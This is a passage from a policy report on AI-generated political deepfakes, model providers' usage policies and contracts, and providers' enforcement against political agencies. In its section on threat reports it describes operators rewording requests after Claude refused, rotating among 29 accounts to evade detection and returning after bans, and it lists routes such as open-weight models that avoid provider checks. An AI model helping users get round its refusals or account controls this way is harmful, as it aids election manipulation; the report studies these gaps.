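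The Netherlands voted five days later. Journalists had revealed that two MPs from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom were behind a Facebook page that posted AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, who led the joint list of Labour and the Greens. Wilders apologised, and Timmermans's side went to the police. This time the public knew who was responsible. However, the duties of a provider or publisher do not apply to politicians who post material themselves, because they are not selling a service. The AI Act's rule on labelling deepfakes did not yet apply either.

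Neither episode tests the regulation on the kind of case it was written for, a paid chain of firms with contracts and invoices. But they suggest that early European deepfakes, like many Indian ones, came through other routes.

Brazil has stronger rules for holding sponsors accountable. Its October 2026 general election was the first under the provision that lets a judge make the defendant explain how a video was made, and it is too soon to know how useful that provision is. Electoral judges can order a video down within days, but penalties go through several levels of appeal. If the courts take as long as they did in the Leitão case, the final rulings on this October's videos will come in 2028.

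### The 2026 US midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project kept the best running count of AI ads in any election so far. By May 2026, it had found 33 ads with about $20 million in spending. Its early September report, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), counted 164 ads and just under $80 million. By mid-October, the count was 220 ads and $137 million. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

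Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026), 88% of the estimated spending. Deck's post-election figure for their share of the ads is 90%.

Most of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. In September, 69% had no AI label, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, or roughly $62 million. In October, 73% of the 220 ads, or about 160, had no label. That share is four points higher than in September, but the difference could easily come from which ads the researchers happened to find.

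The project's search method probably makes labels look more common than they were. Its staff search for ads with an AI label, follow up news reports and flag suspicious visuals themselves, which makes an ad with a label much easier to find than a convincing fake without one. The project describes its totals as an undercount for the same reason.

The 160 unlabelled ads cannot all be counted as breaches of the law, because the project includes any ad that AI generated or enhanced, while most state laws cover only deceptive depictions of real people, often only close to the vote. The 220 ads ran in 34 states, some of which have no rule. Georgia, for example, did not require a label on the fakes of Senator Jon Ossoff. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the project's three directors, attribute the missing labels to this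 patchwork of state laws. Measuring enforcement would require the share of unlabelled ads that broke a law in the state where they ran, which cannot be worked out from the project's totals.

In Montana, complaints under state law about doctored mailers ended in a dismissal, followed by an injunction protecting the committee behind the mailers. At the federal level, a complaint could only join the FEC's backlog. In the autumn of 2026, a campaign could reasonably conclude that it would face no consequences before polling day for leaving off the label.

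The agencies remained almost invisible. The project sorts its ads by sponsor and party, and reporting on individual ads has named sponsors such as Ken Paxton's campaign, the Senate Leadership Fund and Front Line Action. Spending reports could lead a journalist to the firm that the sponsor paid, but no further. EconoTimes, for example, cites a federal filing that lists $92,187.50 of spending against Abdul El-Sayed, the Senate candidate in Michigan.

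Dan Bartel, who coordinates advertising for the Montana committee, is the closest thing to a named consultant in these cases. His name is public because he sued to overturn the law.

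## Do model providers' usage policies bind a campaign's subcontractors?

Election authorities have seldom held the firms that make AI campaign clips accountable, but most of those firms use tools from companies that can end their access. A model provider's usage policy is part of the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. It therefore binds a subcontractor that uses its own account, or the agency if the account belongs to the agency. It rarely binds the political party, which neither accepts the terms nor uses the tool.

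### What the policies forbid

Almost every major provider bans deceptive impersonation. They disagree about whether a campaign may use their models at all.

OpenAI has the most detailed rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "political campaigning" alongside lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which the software company Databricks reproduces in its documentation, contain the same words, so the ban was in place throughout the 2026 midterm campaign.

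OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is narrower than it sounds. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to write internal memos, summarise polls or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to send campaign emails automatically, run a chatbot for voters, or decide which voter should get which message. Messages written for particular groups of voters are banned even if a human checks each one. These rules apply to every user, so they bind a studio even though it is not a campaign.

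The clip in the running example may not count as "scaled", since the agency posts only one video, once, but the studio would still break OpenAI's rules. The help page lists "deceptive synthetic media" among its prohibited examples, and OpenAI separately forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also require express consent to reproduce a real person's likeness with its image and video tools. If the agency had drafted the rival's invented lines in ChatGPT, the exception for speeches and scripts would not cover them, because no person was going to deliver them.

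Anthropic takes nearly the opposite approach to campaign work. Its model Claude is more relevant to the agency's script than to the clip. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. It allows campaign work but bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including fabricated statements and undisclosed synthetic media. It also bans concealing who sponsors a political message and spreading content through outlets that pretend to be independent. An agency that used Claude to write posts for a network of proxy pages would break those rules even if every post were true.

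Anthropic used to ban all campaign content. In its 2025 *Usage Policy Update*, the company explained that users had found that the ban hindered policy research and political writing, and that it would instead prohibit deception and voter targeting. The current policy has no separate ban on voter targeting, though it still restricts some kinds of profiling.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed on 17 December 2024, forbids impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", and has a similar rule on misleading claims about democratic processes. It does not forbid campaigning. A clearly labelled deepfake of a rival could therefore comply with Google's impersonation rule while breaking OpenAI's consent rule. Google may also make exceptions for artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

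SpaceXSI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, operated as xAI until 2026. Its acceptable use policy, in effect from 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026), bans deceptive impersonation, portraying a person in a false light, and removing watermarks or provenance data, but has no rule on campaigning. It also bans using a website to sell outputs that break its rules, which would cover a studio that advertised deepfakes of politicians online.

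The image generator Midjourney has the broadest ban. Its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, prohibit generating images "for political campaigns" or to try to influence an election. Under that wording, even a flattering portrait of the sponsor's own candidate is a breach. ElevenLabs' rule at the time of the fake Biden call was narrower and depended on whether the speaker had given permission.

| Provider | Date of policy | Deepfake of a rival | Campaign work | Voter targeting |
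|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | Banned without consent if it could pass as real | Bulk messaging banned; internal work and help with speeches allowed | Banned |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Banned unless disclosed as synthetic | Allowed | No separate ban |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Allowed | No rule |
| SpaceXSI | 14 August 2026 | Banned if deceptive | Allowed | No rule |

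All four companies would treat the clip in the example as a breach of their usage policies, but it is hard to find someone who has promised to follow those policies and has something to lose by breaking them.

### Why the contract stops at the account holder

A contract can impose duties only on the people who made it, a rule called *privity*, so the studio's promise to the provider does not bind the agency or the party.

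Many legal systems let an outsider enforce a contract made for the outsider's benefit. The standard contracts prevent the rival from using that exception, even though the rule against impersonation exists partly to protect people like the rival. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's agreement with business customers denies third parties any right to sue under it, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, dated 27 October, do much the same.

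A provider can try to get around privity in two ways, but neither works well here. If the studio had opened the account on the agency's behalf and with its permission, the law of agency would make the agency a party to the contract. A studio that pays for its own subscription and uses it for many clients has not done that. American and English courts also allow a company to sue someone who knowingly induces another person to break a contract with it. An agency that told the studio to ignore a tool's rules would risk such a lawsuit, but the party would not, because it never learned which tool the studio used.

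Providers extend their usage policies to subcontractors mainly by making the customer responsible for other people's use of the model. How far that responsibility goes depends on how each contract defines those people.

Under OpenAI's agreement, the *customer* is the organisation that accepts the terms. An *end user* is anyone who uses the customer's account or an app the customer has built, which can include employees, consultants and the customer's own clients. An *affiliate* is a company that controls the customer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. The customer must not let end users break the usage policies and is responsible for everything that happens under its account. The same clauses on accounts and end users appear in OpenAI (2026), a version that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026 for sale through a reseller.

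SpaceXSI distinguishes *permitted users*, such as employees and contractors working solely on the customer's behalf, from the end users of the customer's products. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who do so through another company's app.

All these definitions depend on access to the tool. The agency in the example commissioned a clip and received a finished file, so it was never a user. Neither was the party, which was one step further from the tool.

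### Flow-down clauses, policing and indemnities

SpaceXSI has the clearest flow-down clause. Its business customers must have "legally enforceable terms of service" with all their permitted users and end users, and those terms must protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. If any of these users breaks the rules, the customer must tell SpaceXSI, help it investigate and cut off the user on reasonable request.

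OpenAI's terms for a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions include a flow-down clause, which requires customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated, keep OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and make their end users do the same. Anthropic requires less for at least one of its business products. Its *Service Specific Terms* require customers who buy Claude for a workplace to tell their users that the usage policy applies, but not to bind those users by contract.

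None of these clauses requires a studio to hold a client to the policy if the client only receives the output. A studio could comply with all of them while giving the agency an unlabelled clip and never mentioning the policy.

OpenAI's rule against using its models to train competing ones, which protects its own business, is wider than its rule on campaigning. It applies whether customers do the work themselves, "for another party, or through someone acting on your behalf". If the campaigning rule had the same wording, it could reach many agencies, because an agency that uses ChatGPT for its emails is already an OpenAI customer. An agency that had a studio make a banned campaign clip with OpenAI's tools would then put its own account in breach. Under the current wording, the agency can argue that its account was never involved. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) come closer to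 covering this case, because they also bar account holders from helping others to break the rules.

Most providers also require an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under OpenAI's agreement, business customers must pay OpenAI's costs if a third party sues it over their content, including what the model generated. If the rival sued OpenAI over the clip, the studio would owe OpenAI its legal fees and any damages. ConductAtlas quotes a similar clause from Anthropic that extends to breaches by the customer's users, and one that Google applies to business users. SpaceXSI normally limits each side's liability to a year's fees, but lifts the limit for the customer's indemnity and the customer's duty to follow the acceptable use policy.

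An indemnity shifts the provider's loss to its customer and gives the rival nothing. It also protects the provider only as far as the customer can pay, and a freelance studio that earned $8,000 from the job could not pay for a serious defamation case.

Small studios also rarely sign the contracts that contain the strictest of these clauses. Someone with an individual subscription usually accepts consumer terms, which are written for a single user and contain little about that user's clients.

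### Five routes to the same clip

The studio could generate the clip in several ways, and the choice determines whom the provider can punish.

In the running example, the studio uses its own account, so the provider can warn the studio, limit its use or close the account. It could also sue for breach of contract, though the sum at stake would rarely justify the expense. Anthropic bars banned customers from returning through another account and bars others from giving them access. The ban applies only to the studio, so the agency can order its next clip from someone else, as Steve Kramer could have done after the fake Biden call.

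If the agency gives the studio a login on its own business account, the studio becomes a consultant whose conduct the agency must answer for. The provider can have the studio's access removed and, if the breach is serious, suspend the agency altogether. A usage policy matters most in this arrangement because the agency, which wrote the false lines, could lose the tool for all its clients, including those who had nothing to do with the clip. Under OpenAI's agreement, sharing a single password is itself a breach. An agency that understands these risks has a reason to have the studio use its own account.

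A party that owns the agency would not normally be answerable to the model provider. Under SpaceXSI's terms, an affiliate may use a customer's account only if the order form names it, and the terms then apply to the affiliate too. An owner that is not named on the form and never uses the account has no duties to SpaceXSI. But if the party buys the account and lets its suppliers use it, the party is the customer and is responsible for all of them. A party that did this to supervise its contractors would take on a risk that a less careful party avoids.

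Many editing programs send requests to a model through an *API*, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. If the studio uses such a program, the software company is the provider's customer and the studio is an end user. SpaceXSI disclaims any direct contract with end users and leaves its customer to enforce the rules against them. The provider may not know the studio's name, but it can block individual requests, ask the software company to remove the studio, or suspend the software company, which would also cut off the program's other customers.

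Since 20 November, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. An ordinary editing program with some AI features doesn't need this approval. If an agency built an app that let its clients generate material, party staff who logged in would be end users, and the provider could demand that the agency remove them. This is one of the few ways a usage policy can affect a party, and the penalty is losing access to the app.

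**A cloud company or reseller.** Some resellers only take the order and the money, and the customer still accepts the provider's own agreement, so the provider has the same powers as in a direct sale. In other cases, a cloud company offers the model as part of its own service, and the studio's main contract may be with that company. Because the cloud company then holds the account, it is the one that can close it, and the model provider may have to rely on it to find the breach.

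Providers try to make their usage policies apply even when other companies sell access to their models. Anthropic applies its policy to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. An xAI agreement, apparently written for a cloud marketplace, requires customers to include an acceptable use policy in their contracts with end users. An agency cannot simply become a reseller itself. OpenAI forbids customers to resell or lease access to an account, and a 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms for US government buyers forbids reselling its services without approval.

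An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, have been published so that anyone can run it on their own computer. The company that published it has no user account to close, so it can restrict use only through the licence. Alibaba released its video model Wan 2.2 in 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence that requires anyone who redistributes the software to include certain notices but does not restrict what it is used for. A studio that made the clip with Wan 2.2 would not break the licence.

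Other open-weight licences do restrict use. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a set of open medical models, people may not use the models for listed purposes "nor allow others" to do so. To enforce a rule like this, the company would have to discover the breach, identify the user and sue, though it might not need to prove a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which no human wrote.

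| Route | Whom the provider can sanction | Effect on the agency | Effect on the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio's own account | The studio | None, unless it induced the breach | None |
| Agency's account | The agency, and the studio's login | May lose the tool for all clients | None, unless the party bought the account |
| App built on the API | The app's maker, which can remove the studio | None, unless it built the app | None, unless its staff use the app |
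| Cloud company or reseller | The account holder, sometimes only through the cloud company | Depends on who holds the account | None |
| Open-weight model | The user, by a lawsuit if the licence restricts use | None | None |

An agency that wants to avoid trouble with a provider can choose the first or last route, which are also the easiest to set up.

### Wider than a statute, and weaker

Usage policies still apply to conduct that most election laws don't cover. Minnesota's deepfake law may not apply to a studio that only makes a deepfake and hands it over, but a usage policy applies as soon as the studio submits its request. Usage policies also apply year-round, while state laws often apply only in the last 90 days of a campaign. Providers can enforce their policies across borders by closing accounts in other countries.

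Providers can also act before a clip exists, while a court order can only take down a clip that people have already seen. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes automated classifiers that look for breaches of its election rules and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Google's page on enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review.

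Private companies can restrict campaign content more than American lawmakers can, because the First Amendment limits only governments. A court would almost certainly strike down a state law that copied Midjourney's ban on campaign images, but Midjourney is free to put the ban in its contracts. Legislators have also left providers largely free to set their own rules, since Utah exempts companies that only supply the technology and the EU's political advertising rules probably do not cover them.

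However, a provider's policy stops applying when the user switches tools. OpenAI's consent rule would prohibit the studio from making even a labelled clip of the rival, but the studio could try Google, whose rule allows impersonation if it is disclosed, or download an open-weight model. A statute applies to the clip whatever software produced it.

The rules can also change quickly, without a vote or public consultation. Anthropic went from banning all campaign content to permitting most of it in one update. The company that makes Grok replaced its business terms at least twice in 2026, with xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) dated 12 May and the SpaceXSI version dated 27 October. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded changes to five sentences of OpenAI's business terms on a single day in June.

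Customers may be under different versions of a provider's usage policies at the same time. Under the 2025 text of OpenAI's agreement, the policies that apply to a business customer generally depend on when it last signed, ordered or renewed. Two agencies on opposite sides of one race could therefore face different rules on campaigning, and neither could look up which rules applied to the other.

Providers can also make exceptions. OpenAI may allow specific partners to do things its policies otherwise prohibit, subject to safeguards and possibly written terms. Its examples concern national security and law enforcement, and there is no sign that it has exempted a campaign. But the policy doesn't require OpenAI to announce exemptions, so one campaign could receive one without its rivals knowing.

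Customers have some ways to contest these decisions. OpenAI invites users to appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and its business customers can take a dispute to arbitration. SpaceXSI usually gives business customers at least two working days to correct a problem before it suspends them, though not if the conduct is illegal. But SpaceXSI's terms allow it to end a contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so a customer that wins a dispute about the rules may still lose its account.

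The rival has much less protection than the banned customer. It can report the clip, but has no right to a decision, reasons or an appeal if the provider does nothing. No public authority enforces a usage policy. Breaking one is not an offence in itself, and an election commission cannot order a provider to apply its own rules to a studio. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it might pursue a provider that advertised a safeguard it did not have, but that would not penalise the agency.

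A provider's logs may be the most useful thing it holds, because they can serve as evidence of who asked for the clip and in what words. SpaceXSI normally deletes what business customers type and receive within 30 days, unless it needs the material for purposes such as investigating a breach. Customers can also choose a setting under which it keeps nothing for more than an hour, and after that it has nothing to hand over, even under a subpoena. If the studio chose that setting, the provider's record of how the studio made the rival speak could be gone before the agency posted the clip. An agency in the EU, by contrast, must keep its records of a political ad for seven years.

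## What have model providers done about political agencies that broke their rules?

Since January 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have closed accounts belonging to at least six firms or marketers that did political work. They named most of the account holders but rarely the clients. The only client publicly known to have lost anything is an American super PAC, which lost a chatbot.

### Dean.Bot and Pemilu.AI

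Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, the super PAC We Deserve Better hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which imitated Dean Phillips and talked with voters in real time. Delphi built the bot on OpenAI's models and held the account, so OpenAI suspended Delphi (Fox Business, *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the developer was "knowingly violating" OpenAI's bans on political campaigning and on impersonating people without consent (Reuters, via Rappler).

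Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that OpenAI's terms allowed the bot, which told users it was an AI tool, according to NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). That explanation is weak because OpenAI's list of banned uses already included campaign chatbots in 2023, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The consent rule was more awkward for the client, a super PAC, which may not coordinate with a candidate and so might have hesitated to ask Phillips for permission.

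Coda Story points out that OpenAI acted only after The Washington Post reported on the bot. OpenAI announced no action against We Deserve Better, which was Delphi's customer rather than OpenAI's. The committee lost access to the model behind its chatbot days before the vote and reportedly planned to try again with open-source software, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

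About three weeks later, Reuters asked OpenAI about Indonesia. Nine senior campaign staffers had told its reporters that OpenAI's models powered many of the AI tools in that country's election, Rappler reported. One tool was Pemilu.AI, an app sold by the political consultant Yose Rizal, who said it used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write campaign strategies and speeches for particular localities. In Tempo's *Artificial Intelligence-based Campaign Platform PEMILU.AI Launched for 2024 General Elections*, chief executive Lucky Djani had advertised accurate recommendations for microtargeting, which means aiming messages at narrow groups of voters.

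OpenAI said it was investigating, but that an initial review had found "no evidence" of anyone using its tools in the election, according to The Star's *Generative AI faces major test in election* (2024). It is more likely that the review missed Rizal's app than that he was wrong about it, since a developer normally knows which model he is paying for. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI probably had an inaccurate picture of how people were using its models, given the many app developers and licences in between. Indonesia voted five days after the story appeared. OpenAI does not seem to have published a result, and there is no sign that Rizal or the politicians who used his app lost access.

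### Firms that sold fake public opinion

The next two cases came from OpenAI's own reports. In May 2024, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts run by STOIC, an Israeli political campaign management firm. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), STOIC used its models to write articles and social media comments and to invent the people who supposedly posted them. The fake accounts praised an Israeli trade union federation and attacked Qatar. In early May, during India's general election, they began criticising the BJP and praising Congress. OpenAI disrupted some of this activity within 24 hours of its start.

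OpenAI published no evidence that Congress paid for those comments. It named the firm but no client, and did not explain how it found the accounts, although the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had described some of the network's output in March. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that Meta announced action against STOIC within a day of OpenAI doing so. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI conceded that "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company".

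The second firm was Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Makati, Metro Manila. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) reports that the firm's accounts produced thousands of short comments in English and Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English, that praised President Bongbong Marcos or mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran.

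The user also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the operation, including statistics on its work and a claim that it had created the five channels to promote Marcos's agenda. OpenAI concluded that the pitches were probably for a "presumed current client" and for future ones, but did not name any clients. A pitch is poor evidence of who is paying, because an agency may run a demonstration at its own expense to win a contract. Comm&Sense had not answered the Inquirer's questions when the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*. OpenAI believes that the same people tried several times to return after the ban.

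Neither operation reached many real people. OpenAI put both in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Every Comm&Sense comment that OpenAI found online had fewer than ten likes, replies or shares.

### The 2026 threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the fullest recent evidence. It covers accounts the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and three of its cases involve people selling political influence.

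Anthropic traced one account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operator used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, aimed mainly at readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The operator had Claude slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, so Anthropic inferred that the agency took whichever side was paying. Anthropic suspected that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but could not confirm who they were. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published nearly identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic acted in December at the earliest, so the network had at least eleven more weeks to publish.

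A second account led to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Its operators used Claude to build a system that sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by census and electoral data and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. They also invented allegations against an opposition politician. When Claude refused a request, they negotiated milder wording and continued. One request sought a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, but this does not prove that his office ordered them. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

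The third operator was a Kenyan marketer who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, some praising the energy minister and others promoting shops. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI told it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. Anthropic considered a link to the ruling coalition plausible but did not find out who had ordered the work.

OpenAI's 2026 reports deal mainly with governments and fraud. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers subjects including scams and an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, while *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts probably from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute. In October the company banned Russian and Iranian accounts, and Huo (2026) reported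 in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians had used ChatGPT to update their bosses.

Google has published less about this kind of misuse. In June, Bernard (2026) noted in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Google's latest bulletin on influence operations mentioned none that used its generative AI products. Google may have found none, or it may report them elsewhere.

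### Who found the breach, and who paid for it

| Account holder or app | Client | How the breach came to light | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | We Deserve Better | Washington Post story | OpenAI suspended the account |
| Pemilu.AI | Indonesian politicians | Reuters questions | OpenAI opened a review; no known result |
| STOIC | OpenAI named none | OpenAI did not explain | OpenAI banned the accounts |
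| Comm&Sense | OpenAI named none | OpenAI did not explain | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| LKM Company | Anthropic could not confirm any | Anthropic's investigations | Anthropic banned the account and its organisation |
| BBS Bilisim | Anthropic named none | Anthropic's internal detection | Anthropic removed the account |
| Kenyan marketer | Anthropic could not identify any | Tip from OpenAI | Anthropic removed the account and its organisation |

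Journalists exposed the first two cases, and the companies reported the rest. This shift probably reflects some progress in detection, but a company's threat reports cover only the accounts it caught. The ones it missed become public only if a reporter or researcher finds them.

The providers named the agencies but not their clients, mostly because they can see an agency's prompts but not its contracts. A provider learns a client's name only if a user types it, and even then the text may be a sales pitch to a prospective client. A public authority could find out more. If someone paid LKM to influence a French vote after October 2025, for example, the EU's political advertising regulation would probably require the agency to record the sponsor's name and give it to a regulator on request.

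Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported sending an election commission the name of an agency, and it isn't clear that any election regulator has received such a lead. Anthropic shared intelligence about its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but didn't specify which authorities or cases. OpenAI informed the "relevant authorities" about the Russian and Iranian accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

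Losing an account is also a mild punishment for an agency that can open another. A man in Bangladesh who made fake news favouring the Awami League party switched between 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid him.

Most suspensions never become public. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, but it does not break the figures down by reason, so they don't show how many bans involved political agencies. Its threat reports don't show this either, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new, which would exclude a freelance studio that lost its subscription over one clip of a candidate. The published case closest to the running example is ElevenLabs' suspension of the magician who cloned Biden's voice, which became public through the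 press.

### The 2026 midterms

OpenAI set up an Election Operations Center for the midterms, to run until officials had counted all the votes. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) quoted OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, Josh Lawson, as saying the centre would help the company "enforce our policies as people head to the polls". A month after the vote, there is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google penalised a campaign or an American agency for breaking their rules during the midterms.

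OpenAI had leads on possible breaches of its rules. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) reproduces a long extract from a Washington Post analysis, which found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. About 30 parties and political action committees had done the same, and the Republican National Committee spent the most, at roughly $9,700. Two candidates stated in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising. In these cases the sponsor itself held the account, so OpenAI could have acted against it directly. The filings do not prove a breach, because OpenAI bans only "scaled" campaign messages, but they gave OpenAI reason to ask how the accounts were being used.

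Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that the rules can seem arbitrary, since a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. He has a point, and consultants will be slow to pass on rules they find arbitrary to their subcontractors. Other consultants expected campaigns to leave AI-made ads to super PACs as the election approached, which would put the account one step further from the candidate.

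Campaigns have a new way to find breaches by their rivals. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a preview of a public tool that checks whether an image carries the watermark or provenance data that OpenAI's products add. A candidate who finds a fake photograph of herself could use it to show OpenAI that the image came from its system. The tool doesn't check video or voices, and a negative result does little to prove that an image came from elsewhere.

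### Do the tools refuse?

A provider that blocks a request does not need to punish anyone afterwards. The most recent independent test of this blocking comes from the same Washington Post analysis. In late July and early August 2026, the newspaper asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. About a month later, it declined the same prompt, explaining that it could not draft such messages for a demographic group. A request for an email seeking donations to a named candidate succeeded and failed on the same day.

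A few prompts can show that a filter sometimes fails, but not how often. Still, the result fits earlier ones. In 2023 the Post got ChatGPT to write messages urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump, and a year later the Mozilla Foundation (2024) used it to produce personalised campaign ads within minutes. OpenAI had told Semafor in April 2023 that it was building a classifier to flag bulk campaign text. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reported that, around the same time, OpenAI stopped FiscalNote, a Washington company, from promoting ChatGPT for political work.

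All three tests used written messages, so they reveal little about whether a video or voice tool would refuse to make the clip in the running example. Anthropic tests how Claude handles election misuse, including, Bernard notes, whether a model would run a campaign on its own. Anthropic runs these tests itself, though, and Claude does not generate pictures, video or sound. OpenAI now responds with a cartoon when asked for a scene that might discourage voting, such as long queues at polling stations, but a fake speech by a rival is a different kind of request.

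The midterm ads are indirect evidence that filters fail or that campaigns avoid them. Viewers cannot tell which software produced the false footage of James Talarico and Jon Ossoff, or whether it was an open-weight model with no provider to refuse the request.

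## Do advertising platforms, trade bodies and contracts fill the gaps?

Many campaigns distribute their content, including any deepfakes that model providers failed to stop, through ads on Google and Meta. Both companies check who is buying an election ad and ask whether AI made it. These checks identify the party but not its agency, and neither company has sold political ads in the EU since autumn 2025. Trade bodies' codes apply to agencies, but the heaviest penalty is expulsion. A contract between the party and the agency can settle which of them pays a fine, but it cannot transfer a prison sentence.

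### Who ticks the box

Google verifies the identity of election advertisers in several countries, including the United States, Britain and India. Google's *Apply for Election Ads verification* requires an agency that advertises for a political party to verify as the party, not as itself. In the running example, Google would add "Paid for by" and the party's name to the clip. An advertiser who gives false information loses the verification and may lose the account.

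Google's *Political content* policy requires advertisers to tick a box marked "Altered or synthetic content" if an election ad contains a realistic fake of a person or event. Cropping and colour correction do not count. Google then adds an AI label to video ads that play within other videos, and to some ads on phones. In other formats the advertiser must add one. Google introduced the box in July 2024, according to its *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024).

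In practice, whoever runs the account ticks the box, often an agency employee. The agency in the example knows whether to tick it because it ordered the clip. A media buyer who receives a finished file from another firm may not know, and Google's policy does not require the buyer to ask. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) raises the same problem for candidates, who may not know that the designers and consultants they hire use AI. It proposes requiring campaigns to itemise their spending on AI and what they used it for.

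If nobody ticks the box, Google can reject the ad, but it gives at least seven days' warning before suspending an account. An agency that leaves the box empty in the last week of a campaign therefore risks losing only the ad. Any suspension would also apply to an account verified in the party's name, so the agency could keep buying ads for other clients through those clients' accounts. Model providers, by contrast, penalise the studio or the agency rather than the party.

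Meta makes political advertisers prove who they are and show who paid. It also announced that they would have to disclose realistic AI-altered images of people or events (Fortune, 2023). Meta now rejects an ad if it finds that the advertiser failed to disclose, and may impose further penalties for repeated failures.

These rules apply less widely than they seem to, because Google does not sell election ads in several of the places with the strictest laws. It bars ads featuring candidates or parties in South Korea, nearly all electoral advertising in Brazil, and ads about state and local races in Washington State. Brazil's new requirement that platforms give advertisers a field for declaring AI use covers only platforms that sell political promotion, so it has no effect at Google.

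Audits have mostly tested whether platforms recognise political ads that buyers do not declare. A platform that misses these ads will not go on to check whether they used AI. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) studied Meta's ads in 16 EU countries and estimated that Meta moderated only 7.7% of undeclared political ads. More than 60% of the ads Meta did moderate as political fell outside its own definition.

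### Google and Meta leave the EU

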